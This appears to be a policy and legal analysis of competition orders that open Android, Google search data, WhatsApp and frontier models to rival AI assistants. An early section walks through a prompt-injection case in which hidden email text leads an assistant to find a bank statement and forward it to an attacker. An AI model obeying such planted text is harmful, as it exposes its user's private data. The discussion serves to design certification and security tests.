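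Context-aware intelligence combines the contents of the screen with information such as the phone's location to make unprompted suggestions. It runs continuously, so the user is less likely to notice when it reads something it shouldn't.

Structured integration lets the assistant perform a set list of tasks inside other apps, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting. Google must include several of its own apps, among them Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Phone. The list limits what the assistant can do, but an assistant that can send messages can still cause considerable harm.

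Screen automation has no such menu. The assistant reads an app's display and presses its buttons as a person would, working in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. This is probably the most dangerous of the five, because the assistant can reach functions that the app's developer never meant to automate.

System integration covers settings such as brightness, Bluetooth and "do not disturb". Its risks are less obvious. For example, an attacker who could silence notifications could hide a bank's fraud warning.

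The features are riskier in combination. Suppose an attacker sends an email with hidden text instructing any assistant to find the latest bank statement and forward it to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text and treats it as an instruction from the user. It finds the statement through central data access and sends it through structured integration with Gmail. No part of Android has malfunctioned, and the user consented to every permission involved. The security organisation OWASP ranked this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as the top vulnerability of language models in 2025, according to *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026).

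The restricted list oddly omits ambient data. An uncertified assistant can receive a live stream from the microphone, camera and screen, on the same consent terms as Google's services. It can't use that stream to operate other apps without a certificate, but it could still send the data to a badly protected server. The Commission seems to have worried more about the actions assistants take than about the data they collect. Anyone drafting a similar order mainly to protect privacy should probably restrict ambient data too.

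### Getting a certificate

An AI assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Other services can apply through a separate process. The order sets out three kinds of condition, which the competition lawyer Alba Ribera Martínez quotes in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026).

The first concerns what the product does and requires an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on what the user wants. This requirement does little for security, because a simple assistant that follows a fixed list of commands may be much harder to hijack but might still have to use the other process.

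The second condition is that the assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks that arise when software acts on someone's behalf, such as prompt injection. The third is that the developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant resists them. Google can't add commercial requirements, such as a fee or a share of revenue.

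These conditions protect the phone and its user, but they don't test whether the underlying model could cause a catastrophe. A certifier can establish that a malicious email won't take over an assistant without testing whether the assistant would help its owner plan a biological attack. An assistant that reliably obeys its owner would do well on the first test and might do badly on the second. The certificate also doesn't cover more capable models that the same lab hasn't released, or whether a model might pursue aims of its own. Outside evaluators who study those dangers need a kind of access that this order doesn't give them.

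Both Google and independent certifiers can assess applications, but Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. A developer who loses an appeal can complain to the Commission, which can fine Google if it has failed to comply with the order, but the process would take far longer than a start-up can usually wait.

Google can also suspend a certified assistant temporarily, without going through revocation, but only if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. Some power of this kind is unavoidable, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular assistant could reach thousands of phones before a regulator could respond.

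### One applicant's calendar

Suppose a small company makes a voice assistant for blind people and wants all 11 features as soon as possible.

| Date | What Google must do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms | Comments on them and starts a security audit |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish final terms and accept applications | Applies the same day |
| 29 May 2027 | Finish assessing the application | Receives its certificate or a refusal |
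| 1 August 2027 | Have the features available in Android 18 | Launches |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several wake words work at once, in Android 19 | Lets users keep "Hey Google" as well |

The final terms come out on the day applications open, so a company that wants to apply immediately has to prepare from the draft. It also has to show that its assistant can safely use features that most phones won't have for another three months. Early test versions of Android will help with this.

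If Google refuses the application on 29 May, the applicant has 36 days to fix the problem, because it must reapply by 4 July to be sure of an answer by 1 August. An applicant short of money might patch only the weakness that Google found instead of looking for others like it. Applications stay open after the launch, so a company that needs until October can apply then and have its answer four weeks later. This reduces the pressure to be ready for the launch, although a developer that expects its competitors to be ready in August may still hurry.

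The extra year for concurrent wake words mainly helps Google. Until Android 19, a blind user who depends on "Hey Google" to make calls may have to give it up to try a new assistant by voice, and few people would do that for a product they don't know.

Google has challenged the order and the search decision at the EU's General Court, arguing that they undermine privacy and create security risks (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, September 2026). An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so these dates stand unless the court orders otherwise.

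### A reversal since the Apple decision

The European Commission added the certification scheme late. The final text also gives Google more time and more control than the draft measures published in April in the *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026).

| | April 2026 draft | July 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Equal access for third parties | Google may require a certificate for five features |
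| Main deadline | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Google's progress reports | Five kinds, with public versions of all | Public version of one kind; the rest if the Commission asks |
| Technical method | Often names the programming interface (API) Google must provide | More often describes the result |

The draft also listed more features than the final decision. Rivals have lost less than the shorter list suggests, because the decision covers proactive suggestions under context-aware intelligence and access to Google's own apps under structured integration.

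In March 2025, the Commission had taken a much stricter line with Apple in a decision, also under Article 6(7), on the iPhone features that devices such as watches and headphones rely on. Apple could not choose which companies benefited. The Commission reasoned that lawmakers had considered letting gatekeepers rely on cybersecurity and data protection but had settled on integrity alone. It also rejected trust as a criterion, because nobody but the gatekeeper can verify whom it trusts.

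Ribera Martínez calls the two decisions a "blatant contradiction". Google may now judge whether a developer is reputable, which is hard to distinguish from judging whether Google trusts it. She thinks the more likely explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as posing a different kind of risk from headphones.

If so, the Commission has a point. Headphones do what their maker built them to do, and the audio they play can't make them forward a bank statement. An assistant's behaviour, however, depends on whatever text it reads. The hijacked assistant in the email example leaves Android intact, so on the narrow reading of integrity in the Apple decision, Google would struggle to justify any test for prompt injection. Authorities that want AI security conditions in an access order therefore need something like the wider reading.

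The difference in risk justifies a test, but it doesn't explain why Google should run it. Google has the same kind of conflict of interest over assistants that Apple had over watches, and Google's is arguably worse, because Scott Morton and the Commission both expect assistants to become the main way people use their phones.

### Can the Commission supervise it?

Ribera Martínez's most practical complaint is that the Commission has made its own job harder. She uses a distinction that the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz drew in 1984 between "police patrols", where a regulator looks for violations itself, and "fire alarms", where it relies on outsiders to report them. Fire alarms take fewer of the regulator's resources, but they work only if outsiders can see the violations.

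Conditions such as "adequately hardened" are hard to check. An authority can verify in minutes whether an outside app can call a particular API, but it needs experts, who may disagree, to decide whether Google was right to find an assistant insufficiently hardened. The Apple decision had used measures such as latency and bandwidth, and even the April draft on Android had fewer of these, as Ribera Martínez noted in Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*.

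A precise test written into the order would go out of date, however, because attackers constantly change their methods. A developer can also train an assistant to resist a published list of attacks without making it much safer against new ones. It therefore makes sense for the order to state the aim and leave the current test to a separate document. The order requires Google's criteria to be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, so the Commission can reject vague terms between February and May 2027. How far this complaint still holds will depend on what the Commission does then.

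She also worries about the move from naming APIs to describing results. If the order says only that a rival must be able to register a wake word, Google can comply through an obscure or unstable route, and the Commission has to test how the phone behaves. The reply to this worry is stronger. A working API can still be slow or drain the battery, and the order requires solutions that are equally effective in speed, energy use and ease of use, which outsiders can measure. If Home Assistant's wake word still uses 15% of the battery on a new phone while Google's uses 1%, Home Assistant's developers can show that something is wrong without access to Google's files.

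The cut in public reporting is harder to defend. Google reports to the Commission every month, but developers will automatically see a public version of only the final report on each feature. By then Google has built the feature, and changing its design is expensive. Some secrecy is reasonable because early reports may describe unreleased products or unfixed flaws, but the draft called only for versions without confidential information. The Commission can still request and publish public versions of the earlier reports, and it would be sensible to do so routinely.

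### Too open, or not open enough?

Google objects to the order in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. It argues that assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the order gives outside apps powerful permissions without this safeguard. Before the decision, Google had warned that deeper access could make fraud and cyberattacks easier, as Android Authority reported in *Google swears (again) that data-sharing rules will help scammers*. Apple raised similar concerns about the draft, including the risk of recording people by accident.

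The email example shows that the danger is real. But for the five restricted features, the order replaces the phone makers' vetting with a test whose first draft Google writes. Google's argument is stronger for ambient data, where an unknown developer needs no certificate to get access to the microphone. It is weakest for wake words, where keeping rivals out forced at least one of them to use a less private design. Vetting by phone makers is also a business arrangement, and Google's payments to manufacturers for default placement helped it keep its position in search.

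Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, responded that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of the data they share, as Hirst (2026) reports in *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*. No one can promise that much about software that strangers can manipulate with instructions. In Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy*, George Colville of the Open Markets Institute argues more modestly that open access would let users choose an assistant designed for privacy or for children instead of the one Apple or Google supplies.

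In Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber predicts that Google will spend years building access that no major assistant uses, because it would work only on Android and only in the EU. His prediction has a good precedent in Apple, which built a complex set of tools for rival browser engines on the iPhone in Europe, where there are still no such engines. Gruber also suggests that Google might remove Gemini's deep integration in Europe, which would put all assistants on equal terms by making Gemini worse. A literal reading of an equal-access rule would allow this, though he doubts that the order does.

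The browser comparison may be too pessimistic, because an assistant's developer can add features to an app it already sells, while a browser maker had to build and maintain a separate product for Europe. Home Assistant plans to use the wake-word access. Gruber is also wrong that Google is allowed no oversight of third-party assistants, since the certification scheme gives it a great deal of oversight. But if the large labs stay away, the order will do less for competition than its supporters expect, and few assistants will go through its security test.

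Năsulea and Năsulea, writing for EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed a different way to divide access before the Commission published its draft. Any registered developer would get ordinary app access. Deep access to the microphone, screen, sensors and AI chips would require an independent audit under the Cyber Resilience Act, and search data would have separate privacy conditions. They argue that the two laws contradict each other, because the DMA requires openness while the Cyber Resilience Act requires that software get only the access it needs.

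That contradiction is smaller than they claim, because a rival that does the same job as Gemini needs roughly the same access, so granting it is compatible with least privilege. Their proposal still improves on the final order by covering ambient data and removing Google's control of the test. Its weaknesses are that most of the Act's requirements were due to apply only from December 2027, four months after the features open, and that lawmakers wrote them for digital products in general. An auditor could find that an assistant encrypts its data and installs its updates properly but miss that it obeys hidden text in emails.

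They also wanted an automatic review when AI capabilities change substantially, since an order written for assistants that read calendars will soon apply to agents that can run a household's finances. The DMA lets the Commission reopen a specification if the facts change materially, but does not require it to. The certification terms are easier to update, though this flexibility is more useful if the updates respond to changes in the dangers than if they respond to Google's product plans.

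The main argument for the order is that waiting would make the problem harder to fix. Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that authorities spent more than a decade on Google's search monopoly with little success, and that preventing a monopoly in assistants would be far easier than undoing one. People usually carry one phone, so an assistant that can't work properly on it has no other way to reach them. The assistant with the most users may also improve fastest by learning from them.

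She concedes that competition between AI services is currently strong, and she can't show that the market is about to tip towards Google. Goldstein and Salib's argument that user data now matters less for improving models also weakens her case. But her case doesn't depend entirely on predicting that the market will tip. If it stays competitive, equal access would require some engineering work from Google and little else, whereas if it tips, a late order might not work at all. This reasoning holds only if the security conditions are good enough, because a wave of hijacked assistants would harm users and probably discredit interoperability orders for years.

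### Who should set the test?

Google knows Android better than any outside body and sees attacks on it first, so it should have a say in what the test contains. But if Google also sets the pass mark, approves the certifiers and chooses the appeal body, it has four ways to keep a competitor out.

Independent certifiers won't solve this problem if applicants can choose their certifier and pay its fee, because the lenient ones will attract the most business, as happened with the vehicle inspection garages that Bennett and colleagues studied. An order could prevent this by having the Commission appoint the certifiers, assign applications at random and set the fee. Google could submit new attacks for inclusion at any time, and a monitoring trustee could choose the members of the appeal body. This arrangement would cost more and take longer to set up than Google's own scheme, but three months of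 consultation would be enough for a first version.

The pass mark needs a number, or at least a method of producing one. Suppose a certifier tries to hijack an assistant 300 times and fails every time. It can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar attempts would succeed. If a million users each received one malicious message a week, a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 hijacked assistants a week. Lowering that upper limit below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes, which automated testing could manage within the four weeks allowed. These results apply only to attacks like those tested, so the certifier also needs people who invent new ones.

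### Should Gemini have to pass?

The Commission describes certification as a test for third-party apps. Google's criteria must be non-discriminatory, which should rule out a standard that Gemini would fail, but nobody can know whether Gemini would fail without testing it.

Security is one reason to test Gemini too. It comes with the phone and will probably have more users than any rival for some time, so a flaw in it would expose more people. Publishing its results alongside the others would also help buyers, who can rarely judge for themselves how well an assistant resists attack.

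A simple rule would bar Google from refusing a rival over a weakness that Gemini shares. That rule alone would let a badly protected Gemini lower the standard for every assistant, so the order would also need a fixed minimum. If Gemini fell below it, switching the assistant off overnight on millions of phones would also cause harm, so Google could have 90 days to repair it, with the most dangerous functions turned off in the meantime. Certified rivals would get the same grace period for flaws of the same severity.

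### Evidence for a suspension

Ribera Martínez objects that the order doesn't specify how strong the "consistent body of evidence" has to be. She points out that Play Protect, Google's automated system for disabling harmful apps, has a record of false alarms. The order also leaves it to Google to assemble the evidence against its competitor.

Requiring near-certainty before a suspension would be a mistake, though. Suppose an assistant has 2 million users who each pay €5 a month, so a day's suspension costs its developer about €333,000. Google suspects an attack that steals €50 each from 10,000 users a day, or €500,000. If we count only those two losses, suspension is worthwhile when the attack is at least 67% likely to be real. If the attack would steal ten times as much, a likelihood of about 7% is enough.

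But Google doesn't bear the €333,000. If it suspends a rival by mistake, it loses nothing and may gain users, so it has reason to act on much weaker evidence than a neutral party would. A short time limit deals with this better than a higher standard of proof. Google could suspend an assistant at once on reasonable suspicion, but it would have to send its evidence to the Commission and the developer the same day, and restore access after 72 hours unless an independent certifier confirmed the danger. It should suspend only the affected feature where that is enough, since an assistant with a flaw in screen automation can usually still set timers. If the certifier found that Google had no reasonable basis for the suspension, Google could have to pay the developer's lost revenue, which would give it a reason to check first.

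### What to publish

Developers need to know the test before they build, and the public needs to know whether the people running it are fair. The order as it stands will make the certification terms public. A better order would also require publishing the pass mark, the names of certified assistants, the number of refusals and suspensions with a short reason for each, and how long decisions took.

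Working attacks should stay secret until the developer has fixed the flaw, perhaps for 90 days at most, because criminals could otherwise use a detailed refusal as instructions. Publishing overall refusal rates carries little of that risk. If Google refused 40% of applicants while independent certifiers refused 10% of a randomly assigned group, the Commission and the rejected developers would have reason to examine Google's refusals.

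## Ordering access to data, messaging platforms and AI models

An AI assistant that works properly on a phone still needs current information, a way to reach people and a capable model. Authorities have ordered Google to share its search data and Meta to open WhatsApp to rival assistants. No authority has yet ordered a lab to supply its model to a competitor. Such an order would matter most for safety, because a customer with enough access to a model can copy much of what it does.

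### Google's search data in Europe

A model learns nothing new after its training ends, so a chatbot has to search the web to answer a question about yesterday's election. Its search component finds pages, ranks them and passes the best ones to the language model, a process called grounding. Google does this well partly because it records what people type, see and click. According to PPC Land's account of the European Commission's full decision, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant have innovative language models but retrieve web content less well than Google's chatbots, which benefit from that record.

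Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to share this data with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymising the people who made the searches. Google has offered a dataset since March 2024. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words over 13 months, which removed 90–100% of distinct queries, and the data was on average four and a half months old when delivered. One company took a licence and bought only a small sample. On 16 July 2026 the Commission issued a specification decision setting out what Google must supply instead from January 2027.

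Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and so fall outside the duty. The Commission disagreed, because a chatbot's search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages much as an ordinary search engine does. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of service there or, if it is less than two years old, more than €50 million in investment.

Before sharing anything, Google may check whether an applicant poses serious cyber security or data protection risks. It can refuse a company that is under EU sanctions, or one controlled by a country that poses such a risk. One warning sign is a law that makes companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so Chinese AI companies will probably struggle to qualify. Google has less discretion here than over Android certificates,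 because it must apply listed criteria and an independent auditor must also approve the applicant. Google can also ask the Commission to exclude a company on grounds of public security.

### Hiding the searchers

Google anonymises search records in several steps. Suppose a woman in Ghent searches for "methotrexate side effects Lieve Baert", where Lieve Baert is her doctor. Google first removes her account, her IP address and the time of day. It then splits the query into the name and three ordinary words, and checks each piece against a list of terms that more than 50 signed-in users have searched for. If the doctor's name isn't on the list, Google drops the whole record.

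If she had typed only "methotrexate side effects", the query would pass even if nobody else had used those exact words. This is the main difference from Google's old method. The Commission estimates that the new test removes only 10–20% of distinct queries. Google must also drop unusually long queries.

The record then gives her district, language and type of device if at least 1,000 signed-in users share that combination on the same day. If fewer do, Google replaces the district with the country, and deletes the record if the group is still too small. A rival can see that she refined her search, but at most three of her queries are linked.

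Contracts address the remaining risk by requiring the recipient to keep the data in a separate environment, delete it after 13 months and never link it to other records or try to identify anyone. According to the European Commission, an independent auditor must approve these arrangements before the recipient gets any data, then check them again within six months and every year after that.

Google told journalists that its security team had taken less than two hours to link queries in the draft scheme to named people. The Commission replied that Google had picked extreme cases, ignored the contractual safeguards, and not shown that an attacker could reliably identify a chosen person, the author of a random record or a large number of users. The Commission's outside experts tried to work out which searches came from the same user. In groups of 1,000 queries, they correctly linked searches on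 similar topics as little as 10% of the time, and did hardly better than chance on unrelated ones. Their report mistakenly gave a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in groups of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%.

Google had an obvious interest in finding the scheme unsafe. It contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and later confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part. But the final decision requires groups of at least 1,000 users, while Google's criticism of the April draft referred to a threshold of 50. The decision also adds a minimum delay of seven days, which the draft lacked. So the Commission was right to take Google's objections seriously.

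Some risk remains, because a combination of common words can identify one person. A recipient that tried to identify someone would face penalties under its contract, but the contract wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the file. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision if new tests show a weakness.

### Paying for the data, and using it

Google wanted to charge what the data was worth to the buyer. The Commission instead limited the price to the extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return on the capital needed. If preparing the dataset costs €12 million once and €6 million a year, and ten companies take part, each pays €1.2 million to join and €600,000 a year. These figures exclude the return on capital and each company's individual costs. Under Google's old tariff, a company with €100 million in European search revenue would have paid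 about €3.3 million for each full quarterly file, or €13.2 million a year. The new price depends on how many companies take part, so if only three remain, each one's annual share rises to €2 million.

Google can add a margin for very large recipients, which the Commission defines partly by a market value of at least €75 billion. The biggest independent labs are worth far more than that, so they may pay more than a small search company.

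The order probably does little to speed up the race to build more capable models. Recipients can't use the data to train general-purpose models or to replicate Google's results systematically, and each can receive it for no more than five years. Customers notice when chatbots invent facts, and better retrieval should also make this less common.

The limit on training may be hard to enforce, because labs also train their main models to decide what to search for and which pages to trust. A lab could describe that training as better grounding, which the order allows. But it must document every model it trains on the data, and an auditor could start with those documents. It must also test each of those models before release to make sure the model doesn't reproduce records in a way that could expose a user. A competition remedy can therefore require a test before deployment, although this test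 covers only the harm that the shared data could cause.

### The American search judgment

Amit Mehta, a US federal judge in Washington, ordered Google to share search data after finding in 2024 that it had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The remedies, which he set out on 2 September 2025, last six years.

Mehta banned Google's exclusive distribution contracts, but he let it keep paying for placement and refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google must also give "qualified competitors" a single snapshot of parts of its search index and some of its data on how people use the results. It doesn't have to share advertising data or the scores it uses to judge the quality of pages. It must also sell these competitors its search results on ordinary commercial terms for up to five years.

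Generative AI played little part in the 2023 trial on whether Google broke the law, but it was central to the hearings on remedies. An OpenAI executive testified that the company had asked Google for access to its search results in 2024 and that Google had refused. Mehta concluded that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been for decades. That made him more cautious about drastic remedies, since competition might weaken Google's dominance without them. But he also applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app, so that Google couldn't secure its position in AI the way it had in search.

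An AI lab can be a qualified competitor if it shows that it plans to invest and compete in general search or search advertising. It must also meet data security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. The Justice Department and the states that sued decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee, so Google can't reject a rival itself, although it can under the European criteria. National security is a broad ground that leaves the government plenty of discretion.

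Mehta priced the data at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more buyer. The European formula is similar but adds a return on capital and sets minimum user numbers. The American judgment also lets Google keep its quality scores private, so it helps a lab build a better search tool without giving the lab Google's own.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing in the meantime. The Justice Department and most of the states filed their own appeal in February. Google's request has some logic, because a court can't make a competitor forget data it has already studied. But delay hurts competitors, which can't plan a product around data they may never get.

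### Reopening WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people in Europe could chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp. The assistants used WhatsApp's business interface, which airlines also use to send boarding passes. Meta then closed the interface to every general-purpose assistant except its own, Meta AI. The dates below come mainly from Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* and PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

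| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta announces the ban, giving existing assistants until 15 January 2026 |
| 4 December 2025 | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission warns Meta that it may impose interim measures |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee |
| 5 May 2026 | Meta defends itself at a hearing |
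| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders free access within five working days |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the EU's General Court |
| 20 October 2026 | The Commission publishes the full decision |

Italy's competition authority had moved faster, imposing its own interim measures in December 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*).

The Commission required an apparent breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, much the same test as the DMA sets for interim measures. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) found that Meta had apparently dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and had then refused access to infrastructure that it had built for other companies and previously opened to them. The harm was urgent because the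 market for AI assistants is young and could settle around a few large companies before the investigation ends.

Meta argued that assistants don't need WhatsApp because people can find them in app stores, on websites and on their devices. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected this argument in the full decision. The argument is a good one for ChatGPT, which became the best-known assistant without depending on WhatsApp, but it is weaker for a small company whose users talk to its assistant mainly in WhatsApp and would have to install a new app to keep using it.

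Meta also cited technical pressure. According to Pinsent Masons, Meta's spokesperson had earlier told Reuters that chatbots strained systems that weren't designed for them. The Commission rejected this argument too. Meta's later offer of paid access probably hurt its case, because charging for a message doesn't reduce the load on the system unless the price is high enough to stop people from sending it.

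The Commission said the fee had that effect. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) called it too high for rivals to sustain. At a hypothetical five cents a message, an assistant that sends each user 300 replies a month would owe €15 per user per month, which few free services could afford. Meta offered a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, but a month is too short to build a business on.

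Meta's best objection, made in a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), is that OpenAI and other very large companies can now use for free a product that many European businesses pay for. A cost-based price like the one for search data would answer this complaint. But calculating it takes time, and an interim order is supposed to preserve the earlier situation. The Commission could reasonably restore free access for now and consider a cost-based price for the final decision.

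The order applies until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, it faces fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, says the Commission has used this power only twice under current EU competition law, the first time in 2019 against the chipmaker Broadcom. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* recounts an older precedent that favours Meta. In 2001 the EU court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within a few months, because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and didn't find the harm irreparable.

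Any general-purpose assistant can use the business interface on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, and the Commission added no security test for AI. Leaving out a test is easier to defend here than it would be on Android, because an assistant on the business interface sees what people send to it but can't read their other chats or press buttons in their banking app. It can still give dangerous answers, which the order does not address.

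The order probably has little effect on the race between AI labs, because Meta only had to return to its old terms and labs had no new launch date to rush towards. In the longer run, the order could reduce the disadvantage of coming second, but it gives labs little reassurance because it is temporary and under appeal.

### Refusing to supply a model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors, but didn't release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A small security company without access could fairly complain that its largest competitors now had a better tool.

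That company would have little recourse under American antitrust law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival phone company complained that Verizon had given rivals poor access to its network. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't oblige Verizon to help its rivals. It reasoned that forced sharing weakens the incentive to invest, turns judges into planners who set prices and terms, and can make it easier for competitors to collude.

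The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell that owner tickets to its mountains even at full price, apparently giving up sales just to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that this case lies at or near the outer limit of the law. Anthropic had never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so it had no earlier arrangement to end, and it continued to sell its other models.

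European law is stricter, but the claimant would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant, which would be difficult in a market with several strong labs. The claimant could argue for a narrower market of models that can break into well-defended software, but even in that market, a lead of a few months would be hard to call dominance.

If the claimant succeeded on that point, the case would depend on which of two rulings applied. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, has no objective justification and concerns something indispensable. An excluded security company would probably fail this test because it could still use other capable models.

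In *Android Auto* (February 2025), Google had refused to let an app for finding car chargers, made by the energy company Enel, work on its in-car system. The Court held that access doesn't have to be indispensable if a dominant company developed the platform for other companies to use. It is enough that access would make the other company's product more attractive to consumers. Lawyers disagree about how widely this ruling applies. Even before Meta's ban, Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* concluded from it that Meta probably couldn't keep rival assistants off WhatsApp, but Steptoe expects indispensability to be a decisive question in the final WhatsApp case.

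For Mythos, the answer depends on what counts as the platform. Anthropic sells access to its models through a programming interface that almost any business can use. A claimant would argue that this interface is the platform and that Mythos is a new feature of it. Anthropic would argue that the platform is Mythos Preview, which it opened only for defensive security work. Anthropic's reading seems more natural, because a company that sells some products to everyone doesn't promise to sell them every product it makes. A discrimination claim might be stronger, since EU law also bars a dominant company from treating comparable business customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage.

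These rules could harm safety. Steptoe explains that authorities can establish abuse more easily when a company withdraws access than when it never gave any. But a lab that discovers a dangerous ability after release may need to withdraw the model at once. If its lawyers worry that this could be treated as abuse, they may advise it to keep new models to itself for longer, which would also keep them from outside researchers. A lab can reduce the legal risk by stating from the start that access is temporary and listing the findings that would end it.

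### Is the safety reason genuine?

Both legal systems let a dominant company defend a refusal, but courts have been sceptical of safety claims that also protect a company's sales. Hilti, which made nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails. It argued that those nails were unsafe, but it hadn't complained to the public authorities responsible for dangerous products. In 1991 an EU court ruled that a dominant company shouldn't take it upon itself to eliminate products it considers dangerous, because that is the authorities' job.

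Anthropic would be in a better position than Hilti because it was restricting its own product, but it would still need a court to extend the existing defence. *Android Auto* allows a company to refuse access to protect the security of its platform, whereas Mythos mainly endangered other people's software. A court should probably accept this wider reason, since it would be strange to let a company refuse access to protect its own servers but not a hospital's.

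The court would then have to decide whether danger was the real reason. It could start with what the lab knew at the time. Test results and internal messages from before the decision are stronger evidence than a report written for the lawsuit, and results from outside testers are stronger still. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This supports a restriction, though it doesn't show how strict the restriction had to be.

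Courts can also consider whether a company applies its reason for refusing access consistently. In a 1992 case, the US Supreme Court doubted Kodak's claim that it had to keep independent repairers away from its machines to protect quality, partly because Kodak let customers repair the machines themselves. A judge could examine a lab's decisions in the same way. Suppose 100 companies pass the same security audit, and 30 of them compete with the lab. If the lab admits 63 of the 70 non-competitors but only six of the 30 competitors, danger is a poor explanation for the difference. The difference would be less damaging to the lab's case if it had admitted companies in order of how many people relied on their software, because that order follows from the programme's purpose.

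The court should also ask whether a milder measure would have worked. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A claimant could say that Anthropic should have done this in April. Anthropic could answer that it needed the two months to build and test the safeguards, and its records should show whether it did so. The June release also counts in its favour, because a company using danger as a pretext would have little reason to end the restriction so soon.

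A lab that restricts a model's release is likely to have commercial motives as well as safety ones, because the restriction saves scarce computing power, attracts publicity and makes the model harder for competitors to copy. These benefits don't disprove the danger, and a judge who required safety to be the only motive would never accept a safety defence from a business. A better test is whether the lab would have imposed the same limits if the excluded companies hadn't been competitors.

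### Distillation and the terms of access

The strongest safety objection to compelled access is that it allows distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model millions of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without ever seeing the original's weights. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $500,000. The resulting model usually falls short of the original, but the developer has avoided much expensive research.

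Labs try to prevent this by banning it in their terms, limiting how much each customer can use, blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's full reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A careless access order would let competitors collect such exchanges without fraud. If it required a lab to treat competitors no worse than its own products, a competitor could demand the full reasoning and object to the usage limits as discrimination.

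Easier distillation would shrink the leader's advantage, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. Labs may also have less reason to rush for a lead that others can copy within weeks. But the leader could respond by keeping its best models for internal use, which would let it race without outside scrutiny. Distillation can also remove safeguards, because a developer that discards the original model's refusals and trains only on its helpful answers may reproduce much of its ability without much of its caution.

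If a court did order access to a model, it could borrow from the search data decision, which limits what recipients do with the data and requires audits to check compliance. Those limits would work less well for a model. An auditor can inspect a file in a separate environment, but a customer that builds a product on a model has to pass the answers on to its own users and can save copies. The court would therefore need to let the lab cap each customer's use, withhold the model's reasoning and watch for the patterns that distillation produces. An independent body could hear complaints that the lab was using these powers to exclude competitors.

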